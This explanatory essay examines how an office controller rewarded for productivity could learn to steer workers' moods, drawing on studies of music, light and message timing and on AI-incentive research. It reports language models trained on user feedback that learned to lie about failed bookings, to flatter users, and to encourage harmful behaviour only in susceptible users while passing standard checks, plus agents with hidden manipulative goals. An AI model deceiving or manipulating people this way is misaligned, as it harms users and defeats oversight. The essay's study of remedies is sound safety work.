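Listeners liked the two kinds of focus music about equally, so pleasantness alone can't explain the result. Orpella and colleagues suggest that the deep focus music was enjoyable but not arousing, while the hits were arousing but not reliably enjoyable. Within the work flow group, people whose mood improved more also sped up more. This fits arousal-mood theory, although the researchers didn't measure arousal directly.

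The size of the effect calls for caution. Two of the paper's authors had advised the app company on how the music should sound and had reviewed the tracks. Each work flow participant heard one continuous piece, while the deep focus and chart-hit groups heard several songs with gaps between them. Ten minutes is also a small part of a working day, and a track that feels energising in the morning may be unbearable by mid-afternoon.

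Many people who listen to music while working choose it themselves. For *The role of mood and arousal in the effect of background music*, Kiss and Linnell (2024) had students do a dull reaction task at home, with and without a playlist of their own. The first experiment, with 106 students, compared music with relative quiet. In the second, 77 other students heard office noise throughout, both with and without music. Music raised mood and arousal in each experiment, and participants reported more focus on the task and less mind-wandering.

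They also responded faster, by about 8 milliseconds in the first experiment. The statistical analysis was consistent with the changes in mood and arousal explaining part of this improvement. But they were also distracted more often by their surroundings or by sensations such as hunger. They all knew when the music was on and already liked to work with it, so the results may not extend to colleagues who prefer silence.

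The office controller would impose sound on people, as a shop does when its staff have to listen to the music it plays for customers. *The sound of cooperation* (Kniffin, Yan and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments in which students played a money game with music playing in the room. In each of 20 rounds, a player received ten tokens and decided how many to put into a pot shared with two anonymous partners. The software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the three players. Each token in the pot therefore returned half a token to every player, so the group gained half a token overall while the contributor lost half a token.

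A first experiment with 78 students compared happy songs, such as "Yellow Submarine" and "Walking on Sunshine", with unfamiliar heavy metal. The happy group contributed more on average in all five rounds the paper tabulates, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. The second experiment had 188 students and added a group without music. Students who heard happy music contributed about 1.7 more tokens per round than students who heard none.

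But their mood was hardly better. Halfway through the game it averaged 14.9 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 14.4 in the group without music, and by the end both groups were at 14.3. Kniffin and colleagues fitted a model that attributes part of the extra cooperation to mood, but the comparison with the group without music gives that little support. They also propose a more direct explanation, that hearing a shared rhythm makes people more inclined to act together. If this second explanation is right, music can change how people work without much effect on their mood.

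Halfway through, the heavy metal had lowered mood to 12.2, about 0.6 standard deviations below silence, while contributions stayed roughly the same as without music. An employer who tracked only contributions would have seen the benefit of the happy songs but missed the harm from the heavy metal. The songs differed in familiarity as well as cheerfulness, and they repeated during the 20-minute session, so some of the bad mood may have been annoyance at hearing the same unfamiliar track again.

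None of these experiments directly compared chosen with imposed music. Imposing it is probably riskier, since people's tastes differ and a worker can't skip a song on a ceiling speaker. Kniffin and colleagues mention the same problem in operating theatres, where anaesthetists worry about music that the surgeon likes but others in the team don't. Headphones would solve most of this problem, but the controller would no longer choose the music unless it ran the playlists.

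### Timing

The timing of a message can affect mood separately from its content. An interruption makes people lose track of what they were doing, and picking it up again takes time and effort. It also blocks progress towards a goal, which tends to irritate them. Batching, which means delivering or reading messages in groups at set times, should reduce both problems, but people may worry about what is piling up.

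In a two-week test in 2019, Fitz and colleagues found that people who received their smartphone notifications in three batches a day reported better mood and more control over their phones than people who received them as usual. People who received none got few of these benefits and became more anxious about what they were missing.

Studies of whether checking email in batches reduces stress have had mixed results. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022) describes an earlier field experiment in which people felt less stressed on days when they checked email three times than on days without a limit. A study that tracked 40 knowledge workers with computer logs and body sensors found no significant link between batching and stress. In a laboratory test, batching reduced stress in emotionally stable people and increased it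 in more anxious ones.

Wijngaards and colleagues then studied a one-month "email challenge" at a Dutch financial firm. The firm selected 112 workers in seven teams and asked four teams to check email only three times a day. Those workers reported fewer interruptions than the other teams. They were also less emotionally exhausted at the end of the month, especially if they received a lot of email or believed that nobody expected instant replies. Work engagement did not change, and the difference in exhaustion had disappeared two weeks later. By then workers were free to go back to their old habits, so the effect may have faded because they stopped limiting how often they checked email.

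The trial has weaknesses that could bias the result in either direction. The firm assigned teams by location rather than at random, to stop colleagues from copying each other. Only 53 people completed the survey at the end of the month. Workers with heavy email loads were more likely to drop out, and workers who found email stressful were more likely to stay.

In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) used a much larger trial to study when a message helps and when it does harm. They followed 1,565 doctors in their first year of hospital training in the United States, a job with very high rates of depression. Every evening, the doctors were asked to rate their mood in an app, with higher numbers meaning better. The app could also send short afternoon messages about mood, exercise or sleep.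 Some were tips, such as a suggestion to enjoy a favourite meal, and others summarised the doctor's own data.

In this micro-randomised trial, a computer randomly assigned each doctor every week, for 26 weeks, to receive one of three kinds of message or no messages at all. An ordinary trial keeps each person in one group for the whole study. In a week with messages, a doctor received three or four on average. With this design, the researchers could test whether the effect of a message depended on how the doctor had felt the week before.

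It did. After a week in which a doctor's mood had averaged 3, a week of messages raised mood by 0.19 points compared with a week without them. After a week averaging 9, messages lowered it by 0.12. The researchers fitted a straight line through all the weeks:

effect of messages = b₀ + b₁ × (last week's mood), with b₁ = −0.052

The messages helped by 0.052 points less for each extra point of mood in the previous week. The natural tendency to recover after a bad week and slip back after a good one can't explain this result, because the doctors who received no messages would have had the same tendency.

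The result favours adaptive timing because the same kind of message had opposite effects at different times. The effect changed from benefit to harm at a mood score a little below 7, and the doctors' median score was 7.3. Most messages on a fixed schedule would therefore arrive when they were more likely to do harm, and over all weeks the messages did lower mood slightly. Sorting people by fixed traits would not have helped much either, since gender and a history of depression only weakly influenced the effect. The researchers suggest sending messages only after a week when mood averaged below 7.

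It isn't clear why messages lowered mood after good weeks. One message told doctors that the average intern's mood drops once the internship begins, which could discourage someone who is enjoying it. But messages about sleep and exercise showed a similar pattern, so the doctors may have been annoyed at being interrupted with advice they didn't need.

The trial also differs from the office controller in important ways. Every message arrived at three in the afternoon, so the trial tested which weeks to send messages in, and its results don't show whether four o'clock is better than nine. The messages were wellness tips that a doctor could ignore. None of these trials tested holding back something a worker may need to know, as the office controller does with a manager's criticism.

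### How large the effects are

The table gives the main results as standardised mean differences, with signs set so that a positive number always means an improvement. The two figures for the cooperation game are calculated from the group averages and spreads that Kniffin and colleagues published.

| Comparison | Outcome | Size | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Work flow" music or office noise | Mood | +0.97 | 97 people online, about ten minutes |
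| Cool-white or standard light (Cochrane) | Alertness | +0.69 | 163 workers in two trials |
| High or low colour temperature (Mu) | Self-rated alertness | +0.37 | Pooled daytime studies |
| Moving clouds or ordinary light | Tension | +0.36 | 18 men, one day under each |
| Happy music or silence | Mood halfway through | +0.16 | 119 students, one short session |
| Unhappy music or silence | Mood halfway through | −0.63 | 128 students, one short session |
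| Messages or none, after a low week | Mood | +0.14 | 1,565 doctors, 26 weeks |
| Messages or none, after a high week | Mood | −0.08 | 1,565 doctors, 26 weeks |

These results aren't fully comparable, even though they share a unit. Orpella and colleagues divided by the spread of changes in mood over a few minutes, while the doctors' figures are divided by the spread of mood averaged over whole weeks. The same change can look bigger or smaller depending on which spread it is divided by.

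Even so, the effects are smaller in longer, more realistic studies. The work flow result would put the average listener ahead of about 83% of people who heard office noise. After a low week, messages would put the average doctor ahead of about 56% of doctors who had an equally low week and received none. The second figure is the better guide to what a company could expect over several months, because it comes from people in a stressful job who had time to get used to the messages.

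In the table, the harm from the heavy metal was about four times as large as the benefit from the happy songs, but one experiment with a handful of songs can't establish that mood is generally easier to worsen than to improve.

### Whether personal tailoring could make them larger

An average effect near zero can result from benefits and harms that cancel out. Suppose brighter light raises mood by 0.3 standard deviations in half of the office and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. Brightening every desk gives an average gain of 0.05. Brightening only the desks of people who benefit gives an average gain of 0.15 across the whole office, three times as much. The gain in practice depends on how widely people's responses vary and on whether the system can predict who will benefit.

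We can roughly estimate the effect of tailoring messages from the doctors' trial if we assume that weekly mood follows a bell curve with the average (7.21) and standard deviation (1.43) that NeCamp and colleagues report. On their fitted line, sending messages every week would change average mood by about −0.03 points, while sending them only when the line predicts a benefit would change it by about +0.02. Averaged over everyone, that benefit is only about a hundredth of a standard deviation. It would be more noticeable to the minority having a terrible month, and a better predictor than last week's mood might increase it.

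NeCamp and colleagues say their rule needs further trials before wide use. But they cite two earlier studies that set the trigger in advance, sending support when a person's mood was outside its usual range or when stress was high. Both studies found that this timing made the messages more effective.

There is less evidence for tailoring to stable characteristics. The email studies suggest that anxious people and heavy email users respond differently from others. But the work flow music improved mood regardless of how anxious or depressed listeners were beforehand, and Bjerrum and colleagues found no sign in their main analysis that morning and evening types respond differently to light. Their sample was small and contained no extreme types, so a difference could still exist. Stefani and colleagues note that there are currently no common recommendations for personalising light.

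A learning system could skip such recommendations and experiment on each worker, but it would need an enormous amount of data. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations takes about 800 observations under each setting, for an 80% chance of success. If the office controller tried one setting on 100 workers and another on the other 100, it could collect that many in eight working days. To learn the same thing about one worker by alternating the settings, it would need 1,600 working days, or more than six years. (These figures treat each day as a separate observation, and steadier workers would need fewer.)

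The controller would therefore have to pool data across workers and learn, for instance, how people generally respond after a slow morning. The doctors' trial used a similar approach, estimating a single line from about 40,000 doctor-weeks of data.

Such a rule also requires a way to tell what state a person is in. The doctors reported their own mood every evening. The office software that Kaur and colleagues tested matched workers' diaries barely more often than chance, so a timing rule that relied on it would send messages almost regardless of whether a worker was having a good or bad week. Asking workers directly would be more accurate if they were willing to give honest answers to a system their employer runs.

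None of these trials tested a system that sets light, sound and message timing for each worker from moment to moment, and there is no such evidence yet from the prototypes that combine several kinds of adjustment. The closest is the small trial of the Japanese drowsiness controller, which adjusted only temperature and light.

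## How a productivity target becomes a mood target

The office controller uses a setting more often when workers close more cases under it, whatever the reason. If some settings increase case closures by changing how people feel, the controller will tend to use them more, even though nobody asked it to affect mood.

A productivity target becomes a mood target only if a setting changes a worker's mood and that mood changes how many cases the worker closes. The mood path is the part of a setting's effect on output that runs through both of these links. Settings can also affect output in other ways. For example, holding a newsletter until lunch saves a worker the time it takes to get back into a case after an interruption, whatever the worker's mood.

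### Reading an incentive from a diagram

An optimiser has an incentive to influence a variable if changing that variable would raise its reward, whether or not anyone asked for the change. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find such incentives with a causal influence diagram, which is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. One point is the system's decision, at least one is its utility (the reward it tries to increase), and the rest are features of the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and arrows into the decision show what the system can observe when it chooses.

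A simple diagram for the office controller contains these chains:

- setting → interruptions → cases closed
- setting → mood → cases closed
- interruptions → mood
- mood → evening exhaustion

Everitt and colleagues call their formal version of the idea an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the system already follows the best possible policy, and imagine that its decision could affect one variable, X, separately from everything else. If X took the value it would have under some decision d, would the expected reward be different? In symbols, the incentive exists when

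E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, where U is the reward. They proved that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the reward.

Mood meets this condition, but evening exhaustion doesn't, because no arrow leads from it to cases closed. The controller therefore has no incentive either to tire people out or to spare them.

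Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, even though its objective doesn't include emotions or opinions.

The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it has to know which arrows to include. For the office controller, the evidence is stronger for the arrow from sound to mood than for the arrow from lighting to mood.

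### Two settings with different routes to the same goal

Suppose workers close 40 cases a day under ordinary conditions, and the controller compares two alternatives. Setting B plays brisk music, which covers some of the chatter and raises arousal. Setting C delivers non-urgent messages in two batches a day.

| Setting | Extra cases through fewer interruptions | Extra cases through raised arousal | Total extra cases per worker per day |
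|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The controller receives only the totals, 43 cases under B and 42 under C, so it picks B. If daily totals have a standard deviation of about 7 cases, the controller could probably detect this 1-case difference (0.14 standard deviations) in eight working days.

The controller would not learn why B works better. It would choose B whether the raised arousal was enthusiasm or unease.

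A controller credited only for effects outside the mood path would score B at 1 and C at 2, so it would pick C. The company would then lose one case per worker per day, or 200 across the office. An employer that wants this kind of controller has to accept lower output, at least by its chosen measure.

That measure may leave out harm to workers. Suppose that people who work under B all day go home exhausted, and that the company, if asked, would consider this as bad as losing 2 cases per worker. B would then be worth 1 case, and C would still be worth 2. C is the better choice whenever the exhaustion is as bad as losing more than 1 case, but the controller keeps choosing B because its reward doesn't include exhaustion.

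Judging the controller on weekly totals might help if tired people close fewer cases the next day, but not if they spend the evening recovering and are rested by morning. It could even make matters worse, because the total goes up if exhausted workers resign and faster ones replace them.

### Evidence that learning systems find these routes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and revealed when the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training. They found that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

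In one of their tests, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's score, so it should not have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common because learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the selection took place.

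Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, in which showing people a topic made them more interested in it. Adding the selection step made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed which types of user stayed on the service. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it can't show how much real readers would change.

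A company could run this kind of selection without realising it. Suppose a vendor installs slightly different controllers in twenty offices and every quarter copies the most successful one to the others. A controller whose settings happened to drive away slow workers would do well in that comparison. A controller can learn to influence mood without this selection, since music can change arousal within minutes and the cases closed that afternoon already count towards the reward.

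Language models can find more elaborate ways to reach a target. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small safety-trained model and trained it further to get thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who wanted approval for it.

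The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

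Williams and colleagues did not test real users, so their results can't show how many people are susceptible. But the results do suggest that a good average can hide bad treatment of a few people, which at 2% of the office would be four workers.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, fuel their anger and reinforce their negative emotions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

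Commercial goals can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on messages preferred by simulated customers, voters or social media users. After one form of training, a model's social media posts beat the untrained version's about 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts containing disinformation also rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though its instructions were to stay truthful.

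The pattern was not universal, since the other model's posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. But its sales pitches became slightly more misleading (2.3% to 2.6%), and real people preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time when El and Zou showed them pairs of pitches. So the gain in persuasiveness with simulated customers carried over to real people, at least for sales.

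A language model may also need less trial and error than the office controller. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. The agents weren't told which manipulative tactics to use, so the experiment is evidence that they can find their own ways to reach an objective. It doesn't show that a harmless goal turns into a harmful one, because the agents had their hidden objectives from the start.

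### From chatbots to buildings

None of these studies tested a building. Learning controllers for buildings usually pursue other goals, such as comfort and low energy use. The system in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) tries to reduce energy use, discomfort and frequent setting changes. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) used heart rate, skin temperature and weather data to predict whether a person would prefer warmer or cooler conditions. They rewarded a controller for predicted comfort and tested it in simulation based on recorded data. The evidence that a building controller would steer moods to raise output is therefore indirect.

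The same basic reasoning applies to offices. A learning system repeats what raises its reward, whether it chooses words or adjusts lamps. Raising output through mood is also simpler than many of the strategies the chatbots learned, since the system only has to find that workers close more cases when the music is on.

The size of the effect probably carries over less well. A chatbot can write almost anything and adapt each sentence to what the person has just said. The office controller has a few lamps, some speakers and a message queue. In realistic trials, these mostly have small effects on mood. Many incentives to influence mood may be too weak for the controller to detect among ordinary variation in the number of cases.

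The controller would also find it much harder to single out susceptible people. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues generated 76,800 different starting points. To detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations using only four workers, the office controller would need about 400 working days, and it would first have to know which four to study. A stronger reaction would take less time to detect, and a vendor that pooled data from hundreds of offices could find such groups much sooner.

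The system becomes much more like a chatbot if it also writes to workers, because an assistant that chooses its own tone can praise, reassure or worry someone in as many ways as a chatbot can. A language model that controlled the building might also already have learned from its training text that brisk music livens people up. Even for chatbots, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that understanding of how AI manipulation works is limited, and calls for more research under realistic conditions.

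### Giving no credit for the mood path

One remedy is to change what the controller is rewarded for. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Their examples include a person's political beliefs, and mood at work arguably qualifies too. Their method rewards a system for what its action would achieve if the delicate part stayed as it would have been under some default action.

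For the office controller, let s₀ be the ordinary setting and M(s₀) the worker's mood under it. The credit for a setting s is then

credit(s) = E[cases under s with mood M(s₀)] − E[cases under s₀ with mood M(s₀)]

For B this is 41 − 40 = 1, and for C it is 42 − 40 = 2.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent evaluates its options as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

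The controller could still respond to a mood it hadn't caused. It could hold back newsletters for someone who arrives exhausted, as long as the benefit came from fewer interruptions. But it would have no reason to cheer that person up.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that removing the incentive doesn't prevent harmful side effects. Suppose setting D holds all non-urgent messages, including thanks from colleagues, until Friday. Fewer interruptions add 4 cases a day, but people feel cut off, and their low mood reduces output by 3. The ordinary controller calculates a total gain of 1 and rejects D. The modified controller leaves out the effect of low mood on output, so it calculates a gain of 4 and chooses D. Removing the reason to steer people's feelings has also removed the only signal that they were unhappy.

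The method is therefore safe only if its unintended effects on mood are unlikely to be bad, which is hard to prove. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Krueger's simulated recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. Interests changed less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still changed somewhat, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

The credit is also difficult to calculate. Fewer interruptions affect output directly, by saving time, and through mood, by making people less irritable. A company can randomly assign workers to be interrupted less, but it can't keep those workers as irritable as they would have been if the interruptions had continued. When one variable affects output in both ways, experiments alone can't separate the two effects, and engineers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

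Inaccurate mood measurement can also lead the controller to choose B again. Suppose the company's measure captures a share q of B's effect through arousal. The controller then credits B with 1 + 2(1 − q) cases, which is more than 2 if q is below one half. Face-reading software that barely beats chance at matching workers' diaries would probably capture less than half.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a version that doesn't require measuring the delicate variable. They would reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so the recommender would gain nothing by changing those preferences. An employer could similarly use old records to predict the number of closed cases from the queue and the number of interruptions, then reward the controller based on that prediction. The prediction would still include some of the effect of mood, because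 people in the old records were probably also in a better mood on days with fewer interruptions.

### Shorter horizons, penalties and limits

Another approach is to stop the system from planning ahead. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method that gives an action no credit for its later consequences. Instead, an overseer judges whether the action is wise. By Everitt's test, this removes the incentive to influence later states, but not the incentive to influence the state within the same step. If a step is a working day, the controller could still use the morning's music to raise the afternoon's output.

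Recommender systems have been moving in the opposite direction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards at the image-sharing service Pinterest that credit a recommendation for what the user does later. The method is meant to keep people using the service, and it penalises signs of a poor experience. But rewarding a system for later behaviour also gives it more opportunities to gain by changing its users.

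A designer can instead penalise such changes directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used past data to predict how a new recommender would alter people's preferences. They compared the predicted preferences with a "safe" alternative, such as how preferences would develop under random recommendations. In their simulation, a recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards one narrow set of preferences, and a short-sighted one did so less. A recommender penalised for moving preferences outside the safe range still kept users engaged.

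The office controller's score could similarly be extra cases − λ × change in mood, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If B shifts arousal by half a standard deviation and C doesn't change it, B scores 3 − 0.5λ and C scores 2, so the controller picks C when λ is above 2. Unlike the path-specific method, the penalty would also lower D's score for making people feel cut off.

The penalty still depends on measuring people's mood and deciding what it would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is over-cautious, because no list of safe changes is complete. A penalty on any change would discourage the controller from cheering up a miserable team. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having no incentive to change people and having an incentive to keep them the same. A badly designed penalty could create that second incentive, so the controller might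 try to calm down workers who became unexpectedly cheerful after good news.

Companies may find it simpler to restrict what the controller can observe or adjust. Removing the camera makes it harder to tailor settings to each person, but the controller can still affect productivity through mood, because it doesn't need to observe mood to do so.

Restricting what the controller can adjust is more effective. Without speakers, it can't use music to raise arousal, and a narrow range of brightness limits what it can do with light. The company could also test a short list of settings for their effects on mood, ask workers about them, and let the controller choose only from that list. This would lose some of the benefit of personal adjustment, but that benefit appears to be small so far. Message timing would remain a concern because it affects both interruptions and feelings.

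### Rewarding well-being

The company could also reward the controller for workers' own ratings of their day instead of for output. Mood would then be a declared target, and the controller would have a reason to reject D. If workers gave their ratings at bedtime, evening exhaustion would count too.

But a system can also learn to influence a rating. Suppose workers fill in a survey at four o'clock. The controller could play pleasant music from half past three and hold a manager's criticism until five past four. Ratings would go up although the day was no better, and the criticism would now spoil the evening. Surveying workers at random times would make this harder, and so would preventing the controller from choosing those times. Neither would help if a setting made people feel good in ways they would later regret.

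Chatbot ratings show that this can happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate data from users who left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for this harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a weakness of training on short-term preferences, though it could also mean that people genuinely like to defer.

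Combining output and well-being in one reward would weaken the incentive to pursue either at the other's expense, but someone would have to decide how many more closed cases would justify leaving an employee in a bad mood for an evening. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines eight possible objectives for systems that can change what people want. Each either risks permitting undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. An employer that adopts any of these remedies would still need to check how the controller affects people's moods once it is running.

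## Three ways an influence on mood can be hidden

If the office controller learns to raise output through mood, workers may not know about it. They may not notice the stimulus, they may notice it but not its effect on them, or they may notice both without knowing the purpose.

| What workers don't know | What the controller does | What they do know |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus | Brightens the lamps so slowly that nobody sees the change | A notice told them that the lighting would keep them alert in the afternoon, and they do feel less sleepy |
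| The effect | Turns the lamps up sharply at two o'clock | They see the change and have read the notice, but they blame their restlessness on coffee |
| The purpose | Plays brisk music after lunch | They hear the music and feel livelier, but think it is a perk |

People can see ordinary room lighting but usually don't notice how it affects them. Suppose bluer light raises a worker's alertness by 0.37 standard deviations, as in the pooled daytime studies. A worker who alternated between two kinds of light and kept a daily diary would need about 230 working days for a good chance of detecting the difference, so the effect can stay hidden without anyone concealing it. Many workers also wouldn't know that the lighting was meant to affect them, since most people assume that office lamps are there to see by.

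Holding back a message hides the influence in a different way, because the recipient can't notice an email that hasn't arrived. A worker who receives criticism at four o'clock can't tell that the manager wrote it at nine unless the message shows when it was written.

The company itself may not know the purpose. If managers believe the music is there to cover chatter, they can sincerely post a notice saying so, and the notice will be wrong. They can't disclose what the controller is doing until they find out.

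### Hearing one's own voice altered

People can respond emotionally to changes they don't notice, even changes in their own voice. Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues built software that changes the emotional tone of a person's voice as they speak (*Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, 2016). According to Waseda University's *How do our own voices affect our emotional states?*, 112 Japanese participants read a short story aloud while listening to themselves. After two minutes, the software gradually made each voice sound happier, sadder or more afraid.

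Most participants did not notice that their voice had been altered. Those who heard a happier version of their voice reported feeling more positive afterwards, and those who heard a sadder version reported feeling less positive. Their skin conductance also changed. Aucouturier and colleagues explain the result with self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their own feelings from their behaviour, such as how cheerful they sound, much as they infer other people's feelings.

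If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear once speakers realise that someone else has altered their voice, because an altered voice is no evidence of how they feel. Only 14% of participants in the first experiment detected the change, which was too few to test the prediction. Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021) therefore made the change easier to detect in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*.

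Forty-eight people read aloud 36 short scenarios, such as receiving good or bad news, and talked about how they would feel. The software raised the speaker's voice by half a semitone and brightened it in a third of the scenarios, lowered and darkened it in another third, and left it alone in the rest. It switched between these versions every four scenarios. Participants then rated how pleasant the feeling would be and how aroused they would be.

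Afterwards, 17 people said they had noticed something wrong with their voice. The other 31 had noticed nothing, or blamed the headphones. Among those 31, the happy voice raised pleasantness ratings by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the unaltered voice. Among the 17, neither altered voice made a significant difference to the ratings.

Some people also seemed to detect the change without being aware of it. About half of the 31 shifted their pitch, mostly in the opposite direction to the software, as speakers do when they correct an error. The happy voice raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations in the conditions where people made no such correction, but did not raise them where people did.

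Both altered voices, by contrast, raised arousal by a little over 0.1 standard deviations whether or not people noticed. An odd-sounding voice may simply be slightly unsettling, in which case knowing about the software would not necessarily help.

The experiment is limited because participants rated how they would feel in imagined situations, not their actual mood. Goupil and colleagues also did not randomly assign who would notice the change. People who noticed may have been listening more critically or been less absorbed in the scenarios, and either could weaken the effect. Only two of the 17 said outright that someone had intentionally manipulated their voice, so the study is better evidence about noticing a stimulus than about learning its purpose.

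### A false heartbeat on the wrist

People can easily feel a wristband that imitates a pulse, so experimenters can hide only its purpose. *The calming effect of a new wearable device* (Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with doppel, a wristband that taps the inside of the wrist with a double beat like a heart's. The researchers told 52 volunteers that the device measured blood pressure and that any vibration was normal. They then gave the volunteers five minutes to prepare a speech about the use of animals in research.

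The doppel device vibrated about 20% more slowly than resting heart rate for 25 participants and stayed off for the other 27. On a scale from 20 to 80, anxiety rose from 30.2 to 38.1 in the vibration group and from 33.1 to 47.0 in the other group. Skin conductance also rose less in the vibration group, but heart rate did not differ significantly between the groups. No participant voiced suspicion about the device's purpose.

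The groups ended up 0.77 standard deviations apart in anxiety, which is large, but the difference in how much anxiety rose only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes doppel. The comparison group felt no vibration, so any gentle, regular distraction might have worked as well as a heartbeat.

Jean Costa and colleagues ran similar experiments. Their EmotionCheck trial involved 67 university students facing a presentation, according to the review *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*. They later tested BoostMeUp, a smartwatch program, on 72 people taking maths tests under pressure. *Boostmeup* reports that a slow pulse from the watch lowered anxiety and raised test scores, and a fast one did the opposite.

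Researchers disagree about why a false pulse works. BoostMeUp relies on people mistaking an outside rhythm for their own heartbeat. If that is the mechanism, telling them the truth should weaken the effect, as with the altered voice. Azevedo and colleagues instead emphasise that people respond to rhythm in general, as they do to slow music, which they don't have to mistake for their own heartbeat. Their trial can't settle this because no participant knew the device's purpose. Doppel's customers do know it, however, since they switch the device on and choose the speed themselves.

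There is less evidence for pulses that match the wearer's real heartbeat. In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) gave thirty people vibrations that matched their heartbeat, sham vibrations or none while they watched frightening and amusing film clips. The matching vibrations seemed to reduce emotional disturbance during the frightening clips, but the effect did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. This doesn't show that a pulse must be deceptive to work. The study was small, and a frightened person's heartbeat is fast, so a real pulse differs from a slow false one in speed as well as accuracy.

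### The Facebook experiment

Facebook's experiment is the best-known case in which users did not know about the stimulus, its effect or its purpose. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed for one week in January 2012. For some users, the software left out a share of friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for others a share of those that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

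The researchers then counted the emotional words that users wrote themselves. When users saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When users saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06.

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. That would put the average affected user below about 50.8% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect an effect of this size in a week, but the office controller would need about 39,000 observations under each setting, which would take roughly a year and a half to collect from its 200 workers.

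It is also unclear how much anyone's mood changed, because the experiment measured the words people wrote. People may have matched the tone of what they read without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues reply that copying alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words when they saw fewer negative ones. That is a fair point, but a feed with less bad news might also make cheerful posts seem more appropriate.

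Removing positive posts also led people to write 3.3% fewer words overall, while removing negative posts reduced the total by only 0.3%. Rewarding a system for activity could therefore lead it to show people cheerful posts.

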